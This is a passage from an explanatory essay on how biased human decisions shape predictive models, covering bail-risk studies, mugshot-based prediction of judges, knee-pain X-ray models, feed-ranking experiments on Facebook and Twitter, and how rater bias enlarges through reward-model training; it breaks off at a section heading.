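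The result depends on extending the trend correctly. The figures in the table imply that 65% of the jailed Black defendants would have committed misconduct. If the true share were 85%, the unwarranted disparity would fall below two points. Arnold and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trend and got similar answers, but each method relies on judges who jailed some people.

Their measure is broader than a correspondence audit. If Black defendants had longer criminal records than white defendants of equal risk, a judge who gave those records the same weight for everyone would pass an audit and still create an unwarranted disparity. In New York, allowing for charges and criminal records reduced the 4.2-point disparity by only 0.7 points.

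A second analysis, which assumes more about how judges decide, found two causes of the disparity. Some judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard, because of preference or mistaken stereotypes. Judges also relied on differences in average risk between the groups, which the law forbids even when the differences are real. The data don't show what any judge believed about race, so the 87% could include both judges who would reject the pattern in their own decisions and judges who would defend it.

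### A model with a larger gap than the judges'

In the companion paper, Arnold and colleagues applied the same test to a model. They trained it on released defendants' misconduct, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done, and left out race, ethnicity and gender. They set it to release 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The unadjusted gap in its recommendations was 10.4 points, about three points wider than the judges' unadjusted gap. This matches the widening in Kleinberg and colleagues' figures.

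A model trained without judges' decisions as labels and without race as an input had an unwarranted disparity nearly twice as large as the judges'. A simpler model, resembling a risk score that many courts use, had a disparity of 6.7 points.

The cause is in the inputs. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, published in a journal the following year, give a formula for models that add up weighted inputs:

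racial gap in scores at equal risk = sum over all inputs of (racial difference in the input at equal risk × the model's weight on that input)

Suppose Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly in the past. If the model adds four points of risk per conviction, this input raises Black defendants' scores by an average of two points. In New York, all twelve inputs Arnold and colleagues used differed by race among defendants of equal risk, and nearly all of them raised Black defendants' scores.

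They adjust the inputs before training to remedy this. For each input, they estimate the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and subtract it from every Black defendant's value. In the example, a Black defendant with three convictions would enter the model with 2.5. They then fit the model again on the adjusted inputs. Equally risky Black and white defendants now have the same average on every input, so any weighted sum of those inputs gives them the same average score. Subtracting the whole racial difference in each input would generally not equalize these scores, because it would also remove differences that reflect real risk.

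The adjustment requires averages for all defendants, including those in jail, so Arnold and colleagues again extended the trend from lenient judges. An ordinary model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than equally risky white defendants. The adjusted model removed this gap, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch" because both fairness and accuracy improved.

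The improvements have separate causes, however. Correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, without adjusting the inputs, reduced the error by about 12.5% and hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then closed the gap but slightly reduced accuracy. The final model therefore improves on both measures only in comparison with a model that ignores the jailed defendants.

The size of the correction also matters for Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation. The ordinary model predicted average risks of 31% for white defendants and 34% for Black defendants, compared with the 34.6% and 43.6% estimated from lenient judges. If those estimates are right, jailed defendants were riskier than the model predicted from their files, and the simulation's first assumption favored the model too much. The simulation's worst case, in which the model kept a smaller advantage, allows for this.

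The adjustment uses each defendant's race, so a court that adopted it to avoid disparate impact might face a claim of disparate treatment.

### How a stricter standard can reverse a bias

A model trained on data from biased selection can also favor the group that the selection was biased against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves this for a selector who sees information missing from the data. Its main example is police searches, but the argument applies equally to bail.

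Suppose groups A and B each have 100 defendants with identical files. In the courtroom, the judge notices things the files omit and can tell that 40 people in each group have a 10% risk of missing court, 40 have a 20% risk and 20 have a 50% risk. The average risk in both groups is 22%. The judge releases members of A with a risk of up to 20%, but members of B only if their risk is 10%. A developer who knows each person's group, but not what the judge noticed, could train three different models:

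| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Released by the judge | 80 | 40 |
| Released and missed court | 12 | 4 |
| Model trained on released defendants' outcomes: predicted risk | 12 / 80 = 15% | 4 / 40 = 10% |
| Model trained on the judge's decisions: predicted chance of release | 80% | 40% |
| Model that counts jailed defendants as missing court: predicted risk | (20 + 12) / 100 = 32% | (60 + 4) / 100 = 64% |

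The first model favors B because the judge's stricter standard let only the safest members of B into the training data, and the model generalizes from their good behavior to the whole group. If the judge had treated the groups alike, the model would have predicted 15% for both.

In general, the first model's prediction combines the average risk of everyone with the same file and the effect of the unrecorded information among the people released. A stricter standard leaves the first part unchanged and makes the second more favorable. The model's predictions for a group therefore become more favorable as the selector becomes more biased against that group, which is Rambachan and Roth's theorem. A more lenient standard has the opposite effect, so a model trained after a period of affirmative action could underrate the people the policy helped.

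The other two models inherit the bias because the judge's strictness changes their labels. Cowgill's model of recruiters also counted people without an interview as failures, yet it could favor the candidates recruiters disfavored because those candidates were much better at passing interviews. Even so, the less often recruiters picked these candidates, the lower the model's estimates for them were.

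The theorem concerns the direction of change, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will favor the disfavored group overall. A favorable prediction can also be wrong. In the example, 22% of each group would miss court if the court released everyone, but the model is wrong about both groups and more wrong about B. Once a court uses a model, the model's recommendations also determine whose outcomes anyone sees, a problem that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses.

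The result also requires the model's inputs to include each person's group or information that reveals it. Otherwise, a biased selector can shift the predictions in either direction, depending on which people the bias adds to or removes from the data. The result can still hold when the selector's judgments are randomly inconsistent.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated this mechanism with New York police records of stops from 2008 to 2013 in which officers had searched someone. They hid the officers' stated reasons from the model and deleted some of the searches to simulate different degrees of bias against Black people. As the simulated bias increased, a model trained on whether the remaining searches found contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained in the other two ways put more there. This confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data, but the researchers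 created the bias themselves.

New York's bail data show no such reversal overall. The judges were stricter with Black defendants, and the outcome-trained model still disadvantaged them at equal risk. The model didn't use race, but inputs such as past convictions worked against them. Correcting for the jailed defendants' missing outcomes barely changed the racial gap in Arnold and colleagues' later model, so selection seems to have had little effect on that gap. Developers therefore can't count on biased selection to offset the bias in criminal records.

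### When the outcome records police decisions

All these results depend on the outcome measuring behavior fairly, and rearrest may not. A rearrest requires an officer to notice an offense and act on it. If police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, the same behavior will produce more rearrests there.

Suppose half the defendants in each group would commit an offense if released before trial, and police would arrest 60% of the white offenders and 80% of the Black offenders. The recorded risk would be 30% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. A judge who jailed exactly the defendants police would have arrested would release 70% of white defendants and 60% of Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues' measure would show no unwarranted disparity, even though both groups would offend at the same rate.

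They acknowledge that their measure covers only the discrimination that bail judges add, and takes as given any discrimination in policing, housing or employment that affects risk. The third of the release gap that they attribute to risk may therefore include discrimination from earlier stages. Rambachan and Roth likewise assume that the outcome is accurate, and note that this assumption would fail if officers fabricated evidence against Black people or ignored evidence against white people.

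Adjusting the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the method relies on recorded misconduct to identify equally risky defendants. The adjustment can remove the effect of past over-policing on a conviction count, but if recorded misconduct has the same bias, the method will treat part of that effect as real risk. Missing a court date is a better label than rearrest because it depends less on police attention and is the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Arnold and colleagues got similar results when they used it as the only outcome.

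## Using a model of the decision-maker to expose discrimination

A model that imitates biased judges or recruiters should not replace them, but researchers can use it to learn how those people decide. They train the model on those people's decisions and examine the patterns it has learned, without using it to make real decisions. The St George's program unintentionally revealed how the people it imitated made decisions.

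### What investigators can ask of an algorithm

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the legal case for this kind of scrutiny. Discrimination is hard to prove because people accused of it may lie, and because honest people often don't know why they chose as they did. A manager who explains a hiring decision may sincerely believe reasons that he or she came up with afterwards.

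Reading a complex model's code won't show what it will do, but an investigator with access can change one feature of an application and see whether the score changes. The investigator can also check which outcome the developers chose to predict, which inputs they allowed and whose records they used. The investigator might then trace a gap in hiring rates to one of those choices, or to disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

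Exposing discrimination this way depends on records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require developers to keep every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and to open them to examination and experiment. If staff can override the algorithm, the records should also show each override, which Earnest allegedly failed to document. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

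Their argument is mainly about algorithms that make or guide decisions. Those algorithms can be tested directly, because if changing an applicant's name changes the score, the name affected how the applicant fared. A model built to study a judge gives weaker evidence, because it only estimates how the judge decides. If changing an input changes the model's prediction, the judge may have reacted to that input or to something that usually goes with it.

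### The predicted judge

Three of the four researchers behind that argument had also worked on the New York bail study. In that study, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model of the judges as well as a model of defendants' behavior. The model of the judges predicted from a defendant's file whether a judge would grant release. The researchers then simulated a court that released defendants in order of that predicted probability. This "predicted judge" outperformed the real judges by a wide margin.

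That is odd at first sight. The model had learned only how judges usually treat a given kind of file, while the judges had the file and the defendant in front of them. Economists commonly assume that when a decision departs from what the recorded facts predict, the decision-maker knew something extra. An invented example shows how to test that assumption. Suppose 10% of 100 low-risk defendants and 40% of 100 high-risk defendants would miss court, and judges release 80 of the first group and 60 of the second. The model then scores the groups at 80% and 60%, so a court that releases 140 people in order of score takes all the low-risk defendants first:

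| | Low-risk released | High-risk released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who pick at random within each group | 80 | 60 | 8 + 24 = 32 |
| Judges who can spot the safer people in each group | 80 | 60 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Predicted judge | 100 | 40 | 10 + 16 = 26 |

The predicted judge beats judges whose departures from their usual pattern are random, and loses to judges whose departures reflect real knowledge. New York's judges looked like the first kind. They may sometimes have noticed something useful, but on balance whatever moved them away from their own pattern made their decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest mood, or a striking detail such as the defendant's appearance. (Like the study's other simulations of replacing judges, this one relies on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved.)

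Other evidence points to inconsistency. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) cite a study that found judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. The effect was larger among judges who had studied there.

The judges' usual pattern of decisions was sounder than their lapses from it. Cowgill's imagined recruiter is the opposite case, in which lapses let in good candidates because the usual preference was mistaken. But a model of this kind averages out only errors that vary from case to case. If the file revealed defendants' race, a consistent racial bias would remain, and releasing people in order of score could increase it, as ranking did in the postcode example.

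### What a mugshot predicts

Ludwig and Mullainathan later followed up the suggestion about appearance in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They trained a neural network to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant before trial, using only the pixels of the booking photo. Their data came from arrests between 2017 and 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Judges there jailed about 23% of defendants before trial.

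The photo model ranked a random jailed defendant above a random released one 62.5% of the time. A model that also had the charge, criminal record, age and gender did so 78% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the photo alone accounted for 12.5 of the fuller model's 28 points above chance, or 45%. It accounted for about a quarter of the variance the fuller model explained. Even the fuller model left most of the variation in the judges' decisions unexplained. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest photo scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent offenses was only 4.8 points.

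Race explained little of the variation in the photo model's scores. Together, race, gender, age, skin tone, four facial traits that psychologists already study (such as trustworthiness) and ordinary people's guesses about who would be jailed explained only 22% of it, and most of that came from gender.

To find out what else the model was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a second network to generate realistic mugshots of people who don't exist. They then altered one of these faces step by step in whatever direction most changed the predicted chance of jail, while keeping the face plausible. In one pair of images made this way, the predicted chance rose from 13% to 41%. The images in such a pair differ mostly in features that affect the model's prediction, whereas two real photos would also differ in countless irrelevant ways.

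The researchers showed 54 people 50 pairs of faces each. The participants guessed which face the judge would jail and were told the right answer after each guess. They started near chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% named something related to grooming. The researchers then matched the training photos on grooming and skin tone, so that neither could help the model, and repeated the exercise with new participants. About 22% of their comments mentioned a wide or full face.

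To check whether judges respond to the two named features, the researchers had 343 other people rate the real mugshots for both. Judges had jailed defendants less often when raters found them well-groomed or heavy-faced. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a jailing rate 2.0 percentage points lower for grooming and 2.8 points lower for heavy faces. These effects are modest, and all the named features together, old and new, explained only 27% of the variation in the photo model's scores.

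People who work with judges also seemed unaware of these features. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail, the only aspect of appearance anyone mentioned was race. A model that can find unsuspected features has an advantage over a correspondence audit, in which researchers can test only the traits they already suspect. If judges do jail people for looking scruffy, few of them would defend it, but no one would have thought to test for it with an audit.

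### Risk, cause and missing reasons

Judges are allowed to take risk into account, and a defendant's face might matter only because it signals risk. Defendants whose photo score was 10 points higher were about 7 points more likely to be jailed. Given how strongly judges reacted to predicted risk in general, it would take an 11.4-point difference in rearrest risk to produce that effect. The actual difference among released defendants was 6.1 points, so risk could explain roughly half of the face's effect. For risk to explain all of it, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants, whose behavior nobody observed, as among released ones.

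Even half may be too high, because police could be quicker to arrest the same kinds of people. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that judges react to signs of risk in a face no more strongly than to signs of risk in a file. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude only tentatively that the judges were making errors.

A harder problem is that judges hear information that is missing from the data, including the police narrative and lawyers' statements. A homeless defendant, for example, may look unkempt and also be hard for the court to contact, which is a legitimate concern. The two features still predicted jail after the researchers controlled for drug arrests and for ratings of each defendant's mental health and social class. But this check is weak because strangers made those ratings from the photo. Islev and colleagues suspected the same problem with gender in their admissions model.

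Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which online participants played the judge. They randomly assigned charges, criminal records and altered faces, so the faces were unrelated to any legitimate reason for jailing someone. Participants chose to jail less groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often. The effect was small, about the same as moving a defendant 4 to 6 places in a risk ranking of 100 people. The experiment shows that such features can sway people making these decisions, but the participants were not judges. To find out whether the features also sway judges, the researchers suggest field experiments, such as changing defendants' grooming before a hearing or varying the size of the screen on which they appear by video.

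A model's bias doesn't prove that the people it learned from were biased. In Callahan (2024), *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, the psychologist and marketing professor Carey Morewedge says that if Amazon's recruiting tool was biased, "it's because Amazon's managers were biased in their hiring decisions". That may be true, but the tool's bias could also have come from how its engineers trained it.

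### Testing a medical scale against patients' pain

The same approach can expose a fault in a measuring scale. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an earlier study in which a model predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians' assessments did. Black patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The cause might lie outside the knee, such as stress, or the standard grading scale might miss damage that is common in other people, since doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations.

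A model trained to predict the radiologist's grade would have copied any such gap in the scale. The researchers instead trained theirs to predict the pain that patients reported, with the X-ray as the only input, so it could learn only the part of the pain that leaves some trace in the image. They tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not in the training data. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the standard grade reduced this difference by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the model's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

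The model predicted pain better than the standard grade did within each racial group, so it had not merely inferred patients' race from the X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients. A version trained without any Black patients is stronger evidence, since it could not have learned to link their race with pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade. Versions trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average.

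If doctors used the model's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees likely to be considered for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that surgery would help these patients, and the researchers could not identify which features of the images the model used. The disparity could arise even if no radiologist was prejudiced, because a doctor who applied the scale correctly to every patient would still have overlooked more of the damage in Black patients' knees.

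### Recognizing one's own bias in a model

A person who sincerely rejects discrimination has to notice their own before they can correct it. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), by Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Morewedge, used nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants to test whether a model could help. In the first, participants saw Airbnb listings with a star rating and a host's name that was distinctively Black or white, and rated how likely they would be to rent each one. The researchers then explained that a host's race can bias these rental ratings, showed each participant a set of them, and asked how likely it was that bias had influenced that set.

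Some participants saw their own ratings, correctly labeled. Others saw their own ratings but were told that an algorithm or another person had made them, and a third group saw the output of a real algorithm trained on their choices. People saw more bias when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, even when the ratings were their own. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in another person's. The pattern held for age, gender and attractiveness too, and among participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group. It did not hold for star ratings, which people readily admitted had influenced them.

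In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge describes a blind spot that keeps people from seeing bias in their own choices. They search their memories for a conscious thought about race, find none and conclude that they weren't biased. When they judge an algorithm or a stranger, they can only look at the pattern of choices. Blaming an algorithm is also less threatening than blaming themselves.

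In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought an algorithm had produced them, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result. But people who correct ratings they attribute to an algorithm may not change how they make their own choices. People who see more bias also don't always see it more accurately. The researchers paid some participants a bonus for matching another participant's judgment of the same ratings, which rewards agreement rather than accuracy. Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* reports that Morewedge describes the work as at an early stage.

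The participants also knew which bias to look for, and people without that help often miss it. In a hiring experiment reported in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 76 of the 130 people who worked with a biased algorithm did not notice the bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy, yet people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. To learn from a model of their own decisions, a recruiter should therefore see it as a record to examine, with the pattern pointed out, and not as a source of advice.

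### Who would build such a model

An employer that modeled its own recruiters would create evidence that someone suing it might demand to see. The bail and mugshot studies could study courts because New York State supplied the bail records and the Mecklenburg sheriff posts mugshots and arrest data on a public website. Private companies have less reason to expose themselves to scrutiny, and those that gave hiring records to Cowgill and to Li and colleagues are not named in the papers.

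Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) note that existing rules give the builders and buyers of algorithms only weak incentives to build them well. The record-keeping that *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* proposes would help with algorithms already in use, since an employer with a screening algorithm would have to preserve evidence of the algorithm's bias. But it would not oblige anyone to model people who decide without an algorithm, and an employer that relied on its managers' hunches would have little evidence to preserve.

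## Facebook's rankings and the difference between quick and considered choices

Social media companies constantly model their users' choices, whereas employers have little reason to model their own recruiters. A feed algorithm predicts which posts a person will click on, like or linger over, and puts those first. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) write in *The Inversion Problem* that it "predicts clicks but hopes to identify preferences". Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that feeds are especially likely to pick up prejudice their users don't want, because people scroll quickly and without much thought. Psychologists have found that snap judgments tend to be more prejudiced than careful ones. An algorithm trained on hasty behavior should therefore be more biased than one trained on slow behavior, even if both learn from the same people.

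### How haste affects a ranking

Agan and colleagues write the chance that a user clicks on an item as:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*(1 − *bg*)))

Here *u* is the item's utility, or how much the user would want it on reflection. The variable *g* is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the user's own group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the bias, which is larger for fast choices. An own-group item with a utility of 2 gets a click 88% of the time. An equally good out-group item gets a click 86% of the time if the bias is 0.1 and 80% of the time if it is 0.3. Slow choices can also have some bias, so the model allows for prejudice that remains after reflection.

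The formula has a flaw. When a click is less likely than not, utility is negative, and the bias then raises the chance of a click on an out-group item. This is probably true of most posts in a feed. Subtracting the bias from the utility would fix the flaw, and the rest of the argument depends only on hasty choices being more biased.

Ranking by predicted clicks can enlarge the bias, as ranking did in the postcode example. Posts with the same recorded features get the same prediction, so predictions vary much less than true click rates but keep the average difference between groups. In one simulation, Agan and colleagues made the average click rate one percentage point higher for own-group posts. Click rates also varied for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one point from recorded features and five points from unrecorded ones. With those numbers, a random own-group post has a higher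 true click rate than a random out-group post about 55% of the time, but a higher predicted click rate about 76% of the time.

Prediction also spreads bias. If users neglect some out-group posts, the algorithm may rank similar posts lower. Because it pools data from many users, someone with no bias can get a feed shaped by other people's biases.

### Choosing films against the clock

To test whether haste matters, the researchers asked people to choose four films from a list of 42 and promised a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review under a randomly assigned name that signaled race and gender, such as "Jamal F." or "Meredith H." Some participants had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Others had five minutes, were told this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds.

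The researchers then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The inputs included the race and gender of both participant and reviewer. Both models ranked films for the same people, whose choices neither had seen in training. "Own-group" means that the reviewer shared the participant's race or gender:

| Participants | Condition | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the model's ranking |
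|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people, roughly representative by race | Unhurried | 1.4 points | About 1 place |
| | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

The experiment with 981 people is fairly good evidence that haste increases favoritism, since participants were randomly assigned to be rushed or not. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. It is less clear that the extra favoritism was prejudice. People in a hurry might use a reviewer's name as a quick clue to whether they would like the film. Agan and colleagues reply that a useful clue should also have mattered to people with more time, but those people could read the review, so they needed the name less. Either way, the rushed choices are a poorer guide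 to what people would choose with time to think.

Among the white men, haste did not increase favoritism, yet both models ranked own-group films higher. A model can therefore produce a clear gap in rankings from choices in which no gap is detectable. This doesn't show that the men were biased, because their results are compatible with no favoritism or with a gap of more than two points, and a model would apply a chance pattern as consistently as a real one. The significance tests on the rankings treat each trained model as fixed and don't account for chance in which participants it learned from, so they can't establish that haste caused the difference between 1.9 and 3.3 places. The definition of "own-group" also left only non-white women in the out-group, about 15% of the recommendations.

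In a third experiment, 757 white men all chose in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order and others in the order given by the model trained on the earlier rushed choices, which put own-group films 8.3 places higher. The model gave a similar boost to films in the participant's favorite genre. Own-group favoritism in the men's choices was 3.6 points with the model's order, compared with an insignificant 0.9 points with the random order. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because out-group items appear lower down and people who see them are less likely to choose them. However, the researchers told the men who saw the model's ranking that it reflected what they would probably like most, which may have encouraged them to trust it.

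*Automating Automaticity* is still a working paper. Agan (2025) registered two larger online experiments under the same title, each with 1,600 white men. Rushed participants would have five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically. According to the entry's history in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, the team changed the main outcome from the effect of haste on favoritism toward the "in-group" to a version that allows race and gender to be examined separately. The entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

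### News Feed and People You May Know

The same researchers looked for this effect by comparing two Facebook rankings. News Feed orders posts, many of them from a user's friends, and learns from users' quick reactions. People You May Know suggests new friends and presumably learns from whom people decide to add. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post. The difference was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation on a combined index.

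Between March and October 2020, 662 American users shared their screens with a researcher over Zoom and scrolled through the first 60 posts in their News Feed. They rated each post made by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the researcher noted the poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions. The team repeated the study with about 200 people in India, mostly recruited through colleges, and defined groups by religion instead of race.

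The table shows how many places higher each system ranked someone from the user's own group, after allowing for the user's rating. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors:

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 (0.78 to 1.60) | −0.24 (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| United States, weighted to match the population | 1.19 (0.38 to 2.01) | 0.35 (−0.52 to 1.23) |
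| India | 1.11 (0.33 to 1.89) | 0.15 (−0.53 to 0.83) |

An advantage of 1.19 places in 60 is small, but a one-standard-deviation increase in how much users wanted to see a post raised it by only 1.69 places. The Americans said they wanted to see own-group and out-group posts about equally, so the ranking favored their own group more than their stated preferences did. This isn't quite a disavowed bias, because nobody asked the participants what they thought of the pattern.

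The two systems clearly differ in the unweighted American data, but the other two rows are weaker evidence. Weighting matters because the sample was young, mostly female and about 40% Asian. After weighting, the researchers still detected no bias in People You May Know, but they could no longer rule out a bias as large as News Feed's. In India, the difference between the two systems falls just short of statistical significance on a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent.

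### Polite answers and other explanations

Participants might have exaggerated their interest in out-group posts to seem unprejudiced, which would make a fair ranking look biased. There are good reasons to doubt that this explains much. Agan and colleagues point out that participants didn't know the study was about race, and when they asked 50 participants what they thought its purpose was, none mentioned race. To hide a preference, participants would also have had to keep a running count of their ratings for each group.

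The researchers' other argument is less convincing. They say politeness should have affected both systems, and they found bias in only one. But participants rated how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted to befriend that person, and there is little reason to be polite about familiarity.

Family ties could also explain the result, since relatives are usually of the same race and Facebook may favor their posts. The researchers asked 120 participants how they knew each person who had posted. Among posts from non-relatives, the own-group advantage was still about 1.2 places.

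Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see how either system works, and that the two differ in more than how much thought users give them. People You May Know may depend heavily on mutual friends, for example, and the out-group members it suggested to Americans shared slightly more friends with the user than the own-group members did. News Feed might favor friends the user often interacts with, who may more often be of the user's own race. So the audits are good evidence of a bias in News Feed, but only suggestive evidence that hasty behavior caused it. The film experiment isolates the effect of haste better, but its task has much less at stake than friendship.

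Another comparison seems to show directly that the feed learned from users' reactions, but its percentages may not be comparable. Of the posts participants most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own group, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The paper also reports that 60% of all the posts by people in these feeds came from the user's own group. The 44.7% and 50.5% must therefore be based on a different set of posts, perhaps one that includes posts from companies. If the 59.9% isn't based on that set too, some of the apparent increase comes from the difference in which posts were counted.

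### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms survey some users about what they want to see. A platform could then learn which kinds of posts get fewer clicks than the answers would predict and rank those posts higher, without labeling anyone's race or religion. This approach treats considered answers as the better guide to what people want, though the researchers concede that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain.

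Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, simulated a simpler remedy on Twitter, which was to rank tweets only by users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting engagement such as replies and retweets. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, and the researchers used the answers to pick the best ten of the roughly twenty.

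The tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the most recent tweets. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred those in the chronological feed. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced anger, partisanship and hostility compared with Twitter's algorithm.

However, it did so almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Agan and colleagues' findings suggest that relying on stated preferences would show people more of the out-group. On Twitter, however, it showed them less. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, unlike the racial and religious favoritism on Facebook.

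Their analysis was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more to choose from. The increase in tweets from users' own side may also be avoidable. Many tweets tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell and users did not see more from their own side.

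### When the slower response fits worse

Agan and colleagues propose that a platform with few survey answers compare a more automatic behavior, such as letting a video play, with a less automatic one, such as commenting. The difference would indicate in which direction acting quickly shifts people's choices, and the platform could extrapolate from it to what they would choose after full consideration.

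Evidence from X (formerly Twitter) complicates that idea. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the values, such as tradition or caring, expressed in the feeds of 715 American users, and compared them with the values the users said they held. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation with users' stated values was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

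Likes and reposts matched users' stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 for both parties, but replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Writing a reply usually takes more effort than tapping a like, but people often reply in order to argue. A platform that treated replies as the more considered signal could therefore move further from what its users say they value. Code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that users who argue with posts they dislike cause the algorithm to show them more, but they haven't tested this causally. There is also little data on replies, which were 6.8% of engagements. That would be only about 65 of the 961 analyzed.

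## Raters' biases in hate-speech filters and reward models

Companies also pay people to judge text, and train models on their judgments. A hate-speech classifier learns from labels such as "offensive" and then flags new posts. A reward model learns from comparisons of two AI answers, and a developer then trains an assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters work from guidelines, which might ask for the more helpful or the less harmful answer. When the guidelines don't settle a choice, raters rely on their own reactions, which enter the data as decision labels.

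### How a dislike becomes a lower reward

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a score *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Nine in ten raters choose at random, and the tenth always picks the standard version. The standard version then wins 45% + 10% = 55% of comparisons, which the formula converts into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If the reward model applies that penalty to AAE in general, it will sometimes prefer a worse answer. For example, an AAE answer that would win 53% of comparisons on its content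 has an advantage of only 0.12, so the penalty gives it the lower score.

The next stage can enlarge the difference. As Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, this training in effect multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the training pursues reward. If the starting model would give either version half the time, the result is:

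| Strength of training | Answers in standard English |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 55% |
| β = 5 | 73% |
| β = 10 | 88% |
| Always give the higher-scoring answer | 100% |

In the last row, the preference of one rater in ten has decided every answer. Ranking enlarged the panel's bias in the same way in the postcode example.

### Tweets that raters called offensive

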